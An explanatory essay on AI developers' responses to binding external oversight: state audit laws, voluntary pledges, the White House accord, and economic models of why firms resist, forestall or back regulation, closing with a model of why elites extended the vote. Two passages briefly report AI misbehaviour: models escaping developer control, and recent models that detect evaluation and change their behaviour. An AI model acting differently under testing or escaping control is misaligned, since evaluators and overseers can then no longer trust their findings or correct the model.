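# How AI developers respond to pressure for binding external oversight

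## What counts as binding oversight, and what developers offer instead

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. California, New York and Illinois now have laws aimed at this small group. All three count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had crossed that threshold by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators were more concerned with catastrophe than everyday harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, concerns single incidents in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A model might do this by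 helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

Few people in this debate still argue that a developer should be the sole judge of its own models. Six large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, accepted outside auditors in principle when they signed a White House accord in September 2026. The remaining dispute is over how much the outsider can do. A company might invite and pay an assessor, choose what to show, and end the visit whenever it likes. A public authority might instead have the right to read the same material and block the model's release. People call both of these oversight, but the invited visit is better described as assurance, meaning evidence or access that a developer voluntarily offers to persuade others that its models and practices are safe.

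### The parties

Managers and founders decide what to train, when to release it and which bills to endorse. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Investors supply the money and have mostly backed fast development. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, which makes any pause expensive, no matter who orders it.

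Technical staff know the models best, and they can object or resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did both that September.

Legislators write the rules, and regulators apply them. In Illinois the regulators are the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The federal government has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News found in *AP sources* (2026) that the centre's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. The arrangement has raised doubts about the centre's independence from politics, which is separate from independence from developers.

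Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are mentioned most often, and most such groups are nonprofits that are small compared with the companies they assess, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The public has less formal standing than anyone else. Its members can vote, protest and switch to other companies. The Illinois Act lets them report a serious safety incident to the state but gives private citizens no right to sue.

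### Four questions

Binding external oversight means checking by a body the developer does not control, under rules the developer cannot change or opt out of at will, with consequences the developer cannot refuse. Few arrangements fully meet that definition, so it helps to ask of each one who sets the standard, who sees the evidence, who can stop a model, and who can end the arrangement.

The standard comes first because auditors need something to measure against. An auditor who checks a company against its own rules can establish whether the company followed them, but the rules themselves may be weak. A government standard doesn't solve this problem if the public can't read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a federal testing scheme whose rules the government kept from public view, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

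Evidence here means test results, incident logs, unreleased models and the reasoning behind a decision to release. Different people may see different amounts of it, and seeing it does not guarantee understanding it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that tests which reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are very hard to build. Some recent models make this harder by detecting that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour.

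Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a model. They also treat a power to stop a model as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. That seems a little harsh on new institutions, which start without a record, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a power shown on an organisation chart works in practice.

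The main difference between promises and law is who can end the arrangement, which is also the easiest question to forget. A company can quickly rewrite its own policy. A contract lasts until it expires or one side breaks it. A company cannot repeal a statute itself, because that takes a legislative majority.

These answers lead to different conclusions in practice. An evaluator working inside the company may learn far more than a state official, but may still have to leave if the company asks.

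### From published policy to a power to block

The arrangements now in use or on offer run roughly from those that cost a developer least control to those that cost it most.

Published policies, in which a company states how it will manage dangerous capabilities, are at the weak end. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the standard example. Its first version dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0.

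In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises, often with a government as host. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to read the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or supervising agency. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or whether anyone must publish the results. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

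In an invited test, a developer gives an outsider access to a model for a limited time. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a scheme in which developers may give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company on an ongoing basis, with access close to that of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman committed OpenAI soon after. A month later, OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, and CNBC found that questions about funding, access and reporting lines remained unanswered.

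Under a disclosure law, the state goes beyond hosting discussions by setting legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents. Developers still make every decision about their models, but they must disclose some of them.

A mandatory audit adds a compulsory outside review. Illinois became the first American state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Act on 6 July 2026. That September, California instead enacted two laws that set standards for the assessors. One covers independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether an AI system complies with state law.

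The strongest arrangement is a government power to block a release. None of the three state laws creates this power for frontier models, so the clearest working example comes from medicine. Companies need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration before they sell an AI-based medical device, and the agency can later order labelling changes or withdraw the authorisation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts over 1,250 authorised devices by early 2025, rates the regime's accountability as strong, and notes that none of the devices uses generative AI. Most are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still judge. The precedent therefore shows that a government can hold this power over AI products, but not that it could use it well on a frontier model.

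### The test on two cases

Anthropic writes its own policy, so it sets the standard. The public sees the evidence in risk reports, which the company may redact, and the company selects the outside reviewers who see it. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review and must approve the reviewers. But the trust is part of the company's own governance, so it restrains the managers more than the company. Only Anthropic can stop a model under the policy, and it can also change or end the policy on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outran safety research.

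The Illinois Act is more mixed. It lists ten matters that a large developer's safety framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capability, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer decides what to promise on each matter, and may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

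*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the New York law, argues that penalising a company for breaching its own framework rewards the company that promises least. The objection also applies to Illinois. There is some sign that developers have noticed the incentive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "compliance framework" alongside its main policy.

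The Act is much stronger on evidence. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must hand over all materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The public then gets a summary and a redacted report. Even the state agency and the attorney general, who can request the report, receive it subject to redactions.

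The Act gives nobody outside the company the power to halt a model on safety grounds, and an auditor who finds a serious failure can only record it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit rule, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

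The Act differs most sharply from a published policy in that the developer cannot end the arrangement by itself. Illinois could repeal the Act, or Congress could override it. A 2026 House discussion draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The Act gives developers one alternative, which is to comply with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent and that also requires independent audits.

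The Illinois Act is binding in that it requires developers to undergo an audit, but it hardly guarantees any particular level of safety, because the developer still writes most of what the auditor checks. The Act has nonetheless changed the status of the developer's own framework. Once the framework duties begin in 2028, a developer that breaks its framework will be violating state law, whereas breaking a promise in a published policy does some harm to its reputation.

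### Resisting, assuring and backing

Developers under pressure to accept this kind of law can respond in three broad ways. They can lobby to defeat, weaken or delay the bill, or to have another law override it. They can offer assurances. Or they can back the law, usually while asking for changes to it.

The Illinois bill drew all of these responses. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that the audit clause would make private firms judge safety without an established national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements.

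A company can do all three at once on different bills, and one document can sometimes fit more than one category. Anthropic supported California's disclosure law, publishes voluntary risk reports, and in 2026 gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. That draft could be read as backing one law or resisting several. Thezvi found good provisions in it but thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is similarly hard to classify. It would build on recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

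A press release saying that a company supports a law reveals little by itself. It is more useful to compare the law with the rules the company would face if that law failed. Companies' assurances should be judged the same way, because they can help bring about a law or make one seem unnecessary. When seven companies gave the Biden White House a set of safety pledges in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, could not tell whether the pledges would lead to regulation or block it.

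## Models of why firms resist, forestall or support regulation

Economists have long asked whether a pledge makes a law more or less likely. Since the 1970s they have modelled how firms respond to the threat of regulation, mostly with polluters in mind. Nearly all of these models assume that a firm works out what each response would cost and picks the cheapest. No company decides quite like that, but the simplification shows which facts a developer's choice between resisting, assuring and backing could depend on.

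### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a legislature is considering a strict law that would cost a developer 100 units and will pass with probability *p*.

If the developer resists, its expected cost is 100*p*, where *p* is the probability that the strict law passes despite the developer's lobbying, which is free in this example. If it offers assurances, such as inviting outside testers and publishing what they find, it spends 15 and cuts the probability of the strict law to 0.4*p*, so its expected cost is 15 + 40*p*. If it backs a lighter law, that law is sure to pass and rules out the strict one. Complying with the lighter law costs 40, but the law also binds the developer's rivals, which is worth 10 to the developer, so the net cost is 30 whatever *p* is.

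Resisting and offering assurances cost the same when 100*p* = 15 + 40*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Offering assurances and backing the lighter law cost the same when 15 + 40*p* = 30, which gives *p* = 0.375. So the developer resists when the chance of the strict law is below 0.25, offers assurances when it is between 0.25 and 0.375, and backs the lighter law when it is above 0.375.

| Chance of the strict law | Resist | Offer assurances | Back the lighter law | Back it when rivals escape |
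|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 43 | 30 | 40 |

The last column leaves out the gain of 10 because it assumes the lighter law lets rivals escape. Backing the law then costs the full 40, so it beats assurances only when 15 + 40*p* is more than 40, which means *p* above 0.625. When *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625, the developer therefore backs the law only if it also covers rivals.

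The example also shows that the option of giving assurances can keep a developer from supporting a law it would otherwise have supported. Without that option, the developer would switch straight from resisting the law to backing it at *p* = 0.3, but with it the developer does not back the law until *p* = 0.375.

The example assumes that promises cut the odds of a law by more than half and that binding rivals is worth 10. Economists have offered reasons for both assumptions.

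### Why a promise can lower the odds of a law

Forestalling means using voluntary measures to make a stricter law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled it on the way a company keeps competitors out of a market. Consumers take the competitors' place in the model. They can enter politics to demand a strict rule, but only at some cost to themselves. The firm first adopts some restraint voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether the extra protection from a law would be worth the cost of getting it.

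Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strict rule would be worth 50 to consumers and that organising to get it would cost them 20. If the firm voluntarily gives them protection worth 31, a law would add only 19, so they don't organise. They end up slightly better off, with 31 instead of the 30 they would net from the law, and the firm avoids the stricter rule. If a campaign group then cut the cost of organising to 5, the firm would have to offer more than 45 to keep consumers from organising. Such groups can therefore get better voluntary protection from an industry without getting a law passed.

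Real people may be easier to satisfy than these consumers. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments concerned pollution, and people may react differently to a technology whose makers warn of catastrophe. But if the finding carries over to AI, the cut from *p* to 0.4*p* is plausible.

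A regulator can also negotiate a firm's promise instead of waiting for it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator who offers a polluter an agreement while legislation is a threat. The polluter will accept any agreement that is cheaper for it than the expected cost of legislation, which is 100*p* in the worked example. The regulator will accept any agreement that does better than it can expect from the legislature. Because an agreement lets the firm choose cheaper methods and saves on administration, some agreement always suits both, at least when there is only one firm.

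A regulator can get better terms from a firm when the threat of legislation is stronger. If legislation would cost the firm 100 and has probability *p* of passing, the firm will accept a voluntary agreement that costs it up to 20 when *p* = 0.2 and up to 60 when *p* = 0.6. Segerson and Miceli found that a strong enough threat can produce the socially optimal level of pollution control, but does not always do so. Weak terms in pledges made when no bill was likely to pass may therefore show only that the firm had little to fear.

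Firms also try to influence the threat of legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the probability of a law depends on a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. A company in that position has reason to lobby against a bill while negotiating a voluntary agreement, because each success in the legislature reduces what it must concede in the agreement. In the model, the two actions are parts of a single strategy, though they would look hypocritical from outside.

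### Who moves first

Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model the timing of self-regulation as a standoff between a firm and a regulator. Public regulation adds monitoring costs for the regulator and paperwork costs for the firm, so both would rather the firm regulated itself. But the firm will do so only if it expects the regulator to step in, and the regulator will step in only if it expects the firm to do nothing. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, so in equilibrium each acts at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

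Let *r* be the yearly discount rate, *s* the regulator's yearly benefit from a firm that regulates itself, and *q* the yearly cost of monitoring one that doesn't. The regulator is indifferent between acting and waiting when the firm starts regulating itself at the rate *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*. If self-regulation costs the firm *c* a year and public regulation costs it *k* more a year, the firm is indifferent between self-regulating and waiting when the regulator acts at the rate *rc*/*k*.

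If *r* = 0.05, *s* = 10, *q* = 2, *c* = 10 and *k* = 5 (invented, like the rest), the firm moves at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator at 0.1, so the regulator moves first one time in three. If monitoring costs more, with *q* = 5, the firm's rate falls to 0.05 and the regulator moves first two times in three. Regulation therefore happens more often when it costs more, contrary to what one would expect, because a regulator facing a higher cost tolerates more delay, and the firm delays for as long as the regulator will tolerate.

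Egorov and Harstad assume that a firm cannot undo its self-regulation. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause suggests that this is a strong assumption for AI. If legislators expected a developer's promises to lapse, those promises would change fewer votes. If they cut the probability only from *p* to 0.8*p*, assurances would cost 15 + 80*p*, which is not the cheapest response at any value of *p*.

### Pressure from activists

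Companies face threats from activists as well as legislators. Around 2000, Greenpeace attacked Coca-Cola for using HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and the company announced that it would eliminate them from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Coca-Cola was facing a wave of bad publicity, a challenge that had nothing to do with supply and demand, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) pointed out.

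*Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) models an activist who wants a firm to change its practices for the benefit of some group, and who has influence only because the public might take up the cause. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier) describes a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. Because an activist has to choose a target, firms have a reason to act early and build a good reputation, hoping the campaign will target another firm.

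Baron also distinguished three reasons a firm may make a concession. It may expect to profit, its managers may want to do good, or an activist may have threatened it. The concession can look the same in each case, so a firm's motive is hard to infer from its conduct.

In Egorov and Harstad's model, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one. They point to Shell, which planned in 1995 to sink an old oil storage platform called the Brent Spar. Sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent during a boycott, and Shell gave in after two months. Years of boycotts over the marketing of infant formula got no credible voluntary action from Nestlé, but led governments to intervene. If the model is right, protests against AI companies should make laws more likely now that several legislatures are active,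 even where the companies don't give in.

### Why a firm might want a law

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short antitrust paper, shows how a firm might gain from rules that bind its rivals. It argues that a dominant firm can do better by making its competitors' production more expensive than by undercutting their prices. A price war loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas raising rivals' costs brings profit straight away, because the rivals produce less and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

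The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how easily customers can do without the product and how readily the smaller firms cut output. The ratio of the rise in the rivals' marginal cost to the rise in the dominant firm's average cost must exceed 1 + *e*/((1 − *m*)*f*), where *e* is the elasticity of demand, *f* the elasticity of the rivals' supply and *m* the dominant firm's market share. If the dominant firm has half the market, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, the rivals' costs must rise more than twice as much as its own. If it has 80 per cent, they must rise more than 3.5 times as much, because the rivals supply less of the market and cuts in their output raise the price less.

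This theory fits some AI proposals much better than others. An annual audit is mostly a fixed cost. It adds little to the cost of serving one more customer, so it does little to raise existing companies' prices. It can deter a newcomer with few customers to spread the cost over, but the revenue threshold in the Illinois audit rule exempts most newcomers. A licence that every developer needed before training a large model would fit the theory far better. Even so, Salop and Scheffman noted that a cost imposed on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers find it hard to enter and customers have no alternative.

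Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry. George Stigler gave the idea its economic form in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he treated regulation as a product. Governments can compel people, which companies cannot do, and an industry can use that power to keep competitors out, hold back substitutes, fix prices or collect subsidies. In return, the industry offers campaign money, jobs and votes. Each member of the public loses too little to follow the matter closely, so the industry usually offers more than they do.

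Stigler's evidence was thinner than his reputation suggests. He found, for example, that states in the 1930s set tighter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report another possible reason, which is that places with long hauls tend to be sparsely populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. They add that the deregulation of American airlines and trucking soon after Stigler published, and the spread of environmental rules that industry had opposed, are hard to reconcile with the claim that industries generally acquire regulation. Sam Peltzman's later version of the theory seems much more believable. In it, the regulator seeks support from every organised group and gives the industry only part of what it wants.

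In the worked example, capture could cut the compliance cost of 40 to perhaps 5, because a developer that helps draft the lighter law can steer it towards things it already does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies have strong incentives to frame problems in ways that favour the rules they are best placed to satisfy, and that capture is easier where technology moves fast and industry knows far more than the regulator. AI fits that description. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that governments and the public know little about these systems beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose. So the information a developer volunteers as an assurance may also shape the law that follows.

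Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected companies to hate costly rules, but they were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the bars were shut. A politician could give the bootleggers what they wanted while talking only about the Baptists' reasons, and regulators were content because the rule was simple to enforce.

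In Yandle's account, unlike in capture, the moral supporters are sincere and affect the outcome. A safety group and an AI company can back the same bill without either deceiving the other. It is usually more useful to ask which details of the bill each would fight to keep.

### When rivals, managers and customers enter

*Free-riding.* In the worked example one developer makes promises, but legislation usually threatens a whole industry. Suppose there are six developers and each supplies a sixth of the reassurance. One developer's promises then cut the probability of legislation by 0.1*p*, which saves it at most 10, while the promises still cost it 15. No developer promises anything, even though all six would be better off promising together whenever *p* is above 0.25.

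Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation makes an agreement less likely, but it doesn't always prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that when a whole industry faces a tax unless it meets a target, some group of firms will still have reason to join an agreement, while the rest benefit from their efforts. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that in negotiations with all firms at once, the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. A joint pledge by six AI companies could therefore reflect the preferences of the most reluctant one.

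*Managers who care about safety.* Some of the people running these companies sincerely fear what they are building. Suppose managers value the safety from the strict law at 30, from the lighter law at 20 and from their own assurances at 5. Resisting now then costs 70*p*, assurances cost 10 + 28*p* and backing costs 10. Assurances are never the cheapest choice, and the developer backs the lighter law once *p* is above about 0.14. Backing also costs 10 for a developer whose managers care nothing for safety but which would gain 30 from binding its rivals, and that developer backs the law from *p* = 0.1. An outsider would have great trouble telling from their testimony which company's managers care about safety.

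A company whose staff sincerely want to do good does not always support strong laws. De Bettignies and Robinson modelled firms whose employees want to correct social ills and create value for the firm by doing so. In some settings, such a firm does best by lobbying for a bad rule and then profiting from being a good citizen under it. An AI company could likewise help keep a law weak and then advertise how far it exceeds the legal minimum, even if its staff believe the advertising.

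*Escaping a race.* A profit-seeking developer may also want restraint because a disaster would end its own profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would put both out of business.

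If both firms race, their profits grow faster but they always face a risk of disaster, which they can remove by both slowing to the pace of safety work. If the yearly risk is constant, slowing is worth more to both firms once that risk exceeds the growth in profits they give up. For example, if racing together raised profits by 10 per cent a year and safety moved at half the racing speed, the firms would give up 5 points of growth by slowing, so mutual restraint would be better for both if the yearly risk of disaster were above 5 per cent.

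Firms won't necessarily restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh found a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing are both stable, because each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Below that range firms race, and above it racing is no longer stable. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide an advanced internal model for a while, since it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own losses, but note that concern for the wider harm would make pacing easier. On this account, a developer could want a binding law without wishing to hurt anyone, because the law would give it confidence that its rival will slow down too. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that this kind of government intervention could mostly protect incumbents' profits.

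*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reached a related conclusion about companies that work together instead of competing. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. A suitable safety standard on both can leave both better off, because each can count on the other's investment. A weak standard on the adapter alone can reduce safety, because the builder can then do less and leave the rest to the adapter.

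*Customers who pay for trust.* If assurances also win business worth 5, they cost 10 + 40*p* and are the best choice when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.5. If they win more than 15, the developer offers them even when no law is expected. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when this happens. It models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. Accidents damage the agencies' reputations, so they will pay more for a safer model.

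In Tsoy's model, competition pushes the businesses that buy from an AI provider to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because it bargains over its fee and receives only part of the value it creates. If it keeps half, for example, it won't make an improvement that costs 10 and is worth 16 to its customers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which is a serious limit here. A customer can avoid a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but paying more for a careful provider does not protect it from a catastrophe caused by another company's AI system.

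*Liability.* A developer that expects lawsuits after an accident has reason to be careful even without new legislation. It may also want a law that limits those lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed letting developers opt in to oversight by government-licensed private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. If the lighter law in the worked example came with protection worth 30, backing it would cost nothing, and the developer would ask for it at any value of *p*.

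Both the liability protection and the oversight in that trade are open to doubt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that courts would probably not hold developers liable for various harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because it is so hard to show who caused them. Protection against such claims would therefore be worth little to developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading oversight proposals, developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It prefers compulsory insurance, which would put the insurers' own money at risk.

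### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the conduct one would expect if each explanation were the main one, and an observation that would count against it.

| Explanation | What a firm would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Improve its promises as a bill gains ground, stopping short of what the bill requires | Promises that grow stricter after the threat has gone |
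| Voluntary agreement | Accept tighter terms from government when a law is more likely | Demanding terms at a time when no law was in prospect |
| Activist pressure | Concede soon after a campaign, or just before one, especially if it is a household name | Obscure firms conceding as much as famous ones |
| Raising rivals' costs | Back rules it already meets and oppose exemptions for small competitors | Support for rules that cost it more than its rivals |
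| Capture | Supply the standards, data and staff that the regulator relies on | A regulator that keeps imposing costs the industry fought |
| Moral and commercial alliance | Back the same bill as safety groups but fight over its details | Laws passing easily with no company standing to gain |
| Escaping a race | Offer to slow down if rivals do, and accept inspection of unreleased models | Refusing checks on itself that would also apply to rivals |
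| Managers' concern for safety | Support a law that is costly, unlikely to pass and spares its rivals | Support that fades when the strict alternative dies |
| Customers or liability | Offer assurances with no bill pending, or ask for legal protection in exchange for oversight | Indifference to whether buyers or courts notice |

Several of the rows overlap. A developer that endorses a law binding every frontier company could be trying to burden its rivals or escape a race, or its managers could be frightened. Its position on exemptions for smaller companies may help to distinguish these motives. A developer trying to keep out newcomers should dislike a revenue threshold, whereas one worried about a race has little reason to object, as long as the exempt companies are far from the frontier. Firms trying to forestall regulation and firms responding to activist pressure should both make a burst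 of promises after a scandal. They can be told apart only later, if the campaign ends while a bill is still alive or the bill dies while the campaign continues.

Evidence of this kind is hard to collect because nobody outside the company can see *p*, the chance of a strict law as the managers judged it when they decided. The managers have every reason to describe that judgement in a way that makes their decision look good. Motives also differ within a company. A safety team may want a law for its own sake, while the policy staff want it because the alternative is worse.

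The example also assumes that a developer's backing makes the lighter law pass, which is often false. A firm gives up nothing by endorsing a bill that is certain to fail or certain to pass anyway, so any kind of firm might do it. An endorsement is better evidence about the firm when the vote was close, the firm's support plausibly changed the result, and the firm did not privately ask for the amendments it declined to ask for in public.

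## Models of why ruling elites share power

The firms in those models give something up because they might otherwise lose more to a law. Political economists have long tried to explain why elites did something similar with political power. After the revolution of 1830, fewer than one French person in a hundred could vote. Even after Britain's Reform Act of 1832, only 813,000 of roughly 24 million people there could vote. By 1920 nearly every adult man in both countries could. Elites passed many of the laws extending the vote, although they could see that poorer voters would want to tax them.

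In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that Western elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. They argued that elites gave people votes instead of promising them money because nobody would have believed the promise.

### A promise nobody believes

In this account, a rich minority holds all political power. The poor majority can sometimes overthrow it, typically during a slump or after a lost war, but at other times the poor would lose more than they gained from a revolt. When revolt is a real threat, the elite can offer to tax itself and give the money to the poor. But if it keeps power, it will set next year's taxes too, and by then the threat may have passed.

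The elite lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the elite could not break it later or would lose too much by doing so. Extending the vote comes much closer to one than offering money does, because the poor would set the taxes themselves and would not have to trust the elite's intentions.

A simplified version of the model shows when transfers are enough to prevent a revolt. The masses earn *y* per period. In each period there is a probability *q* that they can revolt, and the elite pays them a transfer *T* only in those periods. A revolt would give them *R* in every period from then on. They value income in the next period at a fraction β of the same income today.

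Let *V* be what a period of threat is worth to the masses, including everything they expect afterwards, and *W* the same for a quiet period. Then:

*V* = *y* + *T* + β[*qV* + (1 − *q*)*W*]

*W* = *y* + β[*qV* + (1 − *q*)*W*]

The two lines differ only by *T*, so *W* = *V* − *T*. Putting that into the first line gives *V* = *y* + *T* + β[*V* − (1 − *q*)*T*], which rearranges to:

(1 − β)*V* = *y* + *T*(1 − β(1 − *q*))

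A revolt is worth *R*/(1 − β), the value of receiving *R* forever. The masses therefore accept the transfers only if *y* + *T*(1 − β(1 − *q*)) is at least *R*. The term β(1 − *q*) lowers the value of the transfers because the next period may be quiet and bring none.

Suppose *y* = 10, *R* = 13 and β = 0.9, and the elite can pay at most *T* = 6 in one period.

| Chance of a threat, *q* | Value to the masses, per period | Do transfers prevent a revolt? |
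|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.87 | No |
| 0.2 | 11.68 | No |
| 0.4 | 12.76 | No |
| 0.6 | 13.84 | Yes |
| 1 | 16.00 | Yes |

Transfers can prevent a revolt only when *q* is at least about 0.44. Below that, the elite can extend the vote. The masses then vote themselves 6 in every period, which gives them 16 and removes any reason to revolt.

A transfer of 3 in every period would have satisfied the masses if they had believed it would continue. Because they didn't, the elite gave them the vote, which cost it twice as much.

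### Rare threats and constant ones

In the model, a well-organised working class that constantly threatens revolt is the most likely to receive money instead of the vote. Its threat will probably return next year, so it can expect the payments to continue and accept them without a change in the constitution. A working class that is strong only occasionally needs to turn that brief strength into something that lasts, such as the vote.

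Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain a contrast between Germany and its neighbours. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and its rulers responded with a welfare state. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote. The comparison is a little awkward because German men over 25 could vote after 1870. They reply that this vote carried little power because landlords controlled it in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came in 1919, after the army's collapse brought the country close to revolution.

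Inequality matters too, because the poor gain more from seizing property when there is more to seize. In the example, raising *R* from 13 to 14 raises the dividing line from 0.44 to about 0.63. A country that redistributes early may therefore avoid pressure for the vote for a long time. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this happened in South Korea and Taiwan. Both governments feared communism, and around 1950 South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Neither country democratised until much later.

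### How solid is the result?

The result depends on the limit on *T*. At *q* = 0.2, a payment of about 10.7 at each threat would prevent a revolt, so an elite that could pay that much would never need to extend the vote. In the 2000 paper, the limit comes from tax avoidance, since above a certain rate people would move their capital into home production that the state cannot tax. The result also depends on how patient the masses are. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would care less about the quiet years ahead, and a transfer of 6 would prevent a revolt even at *q* = 0.2.

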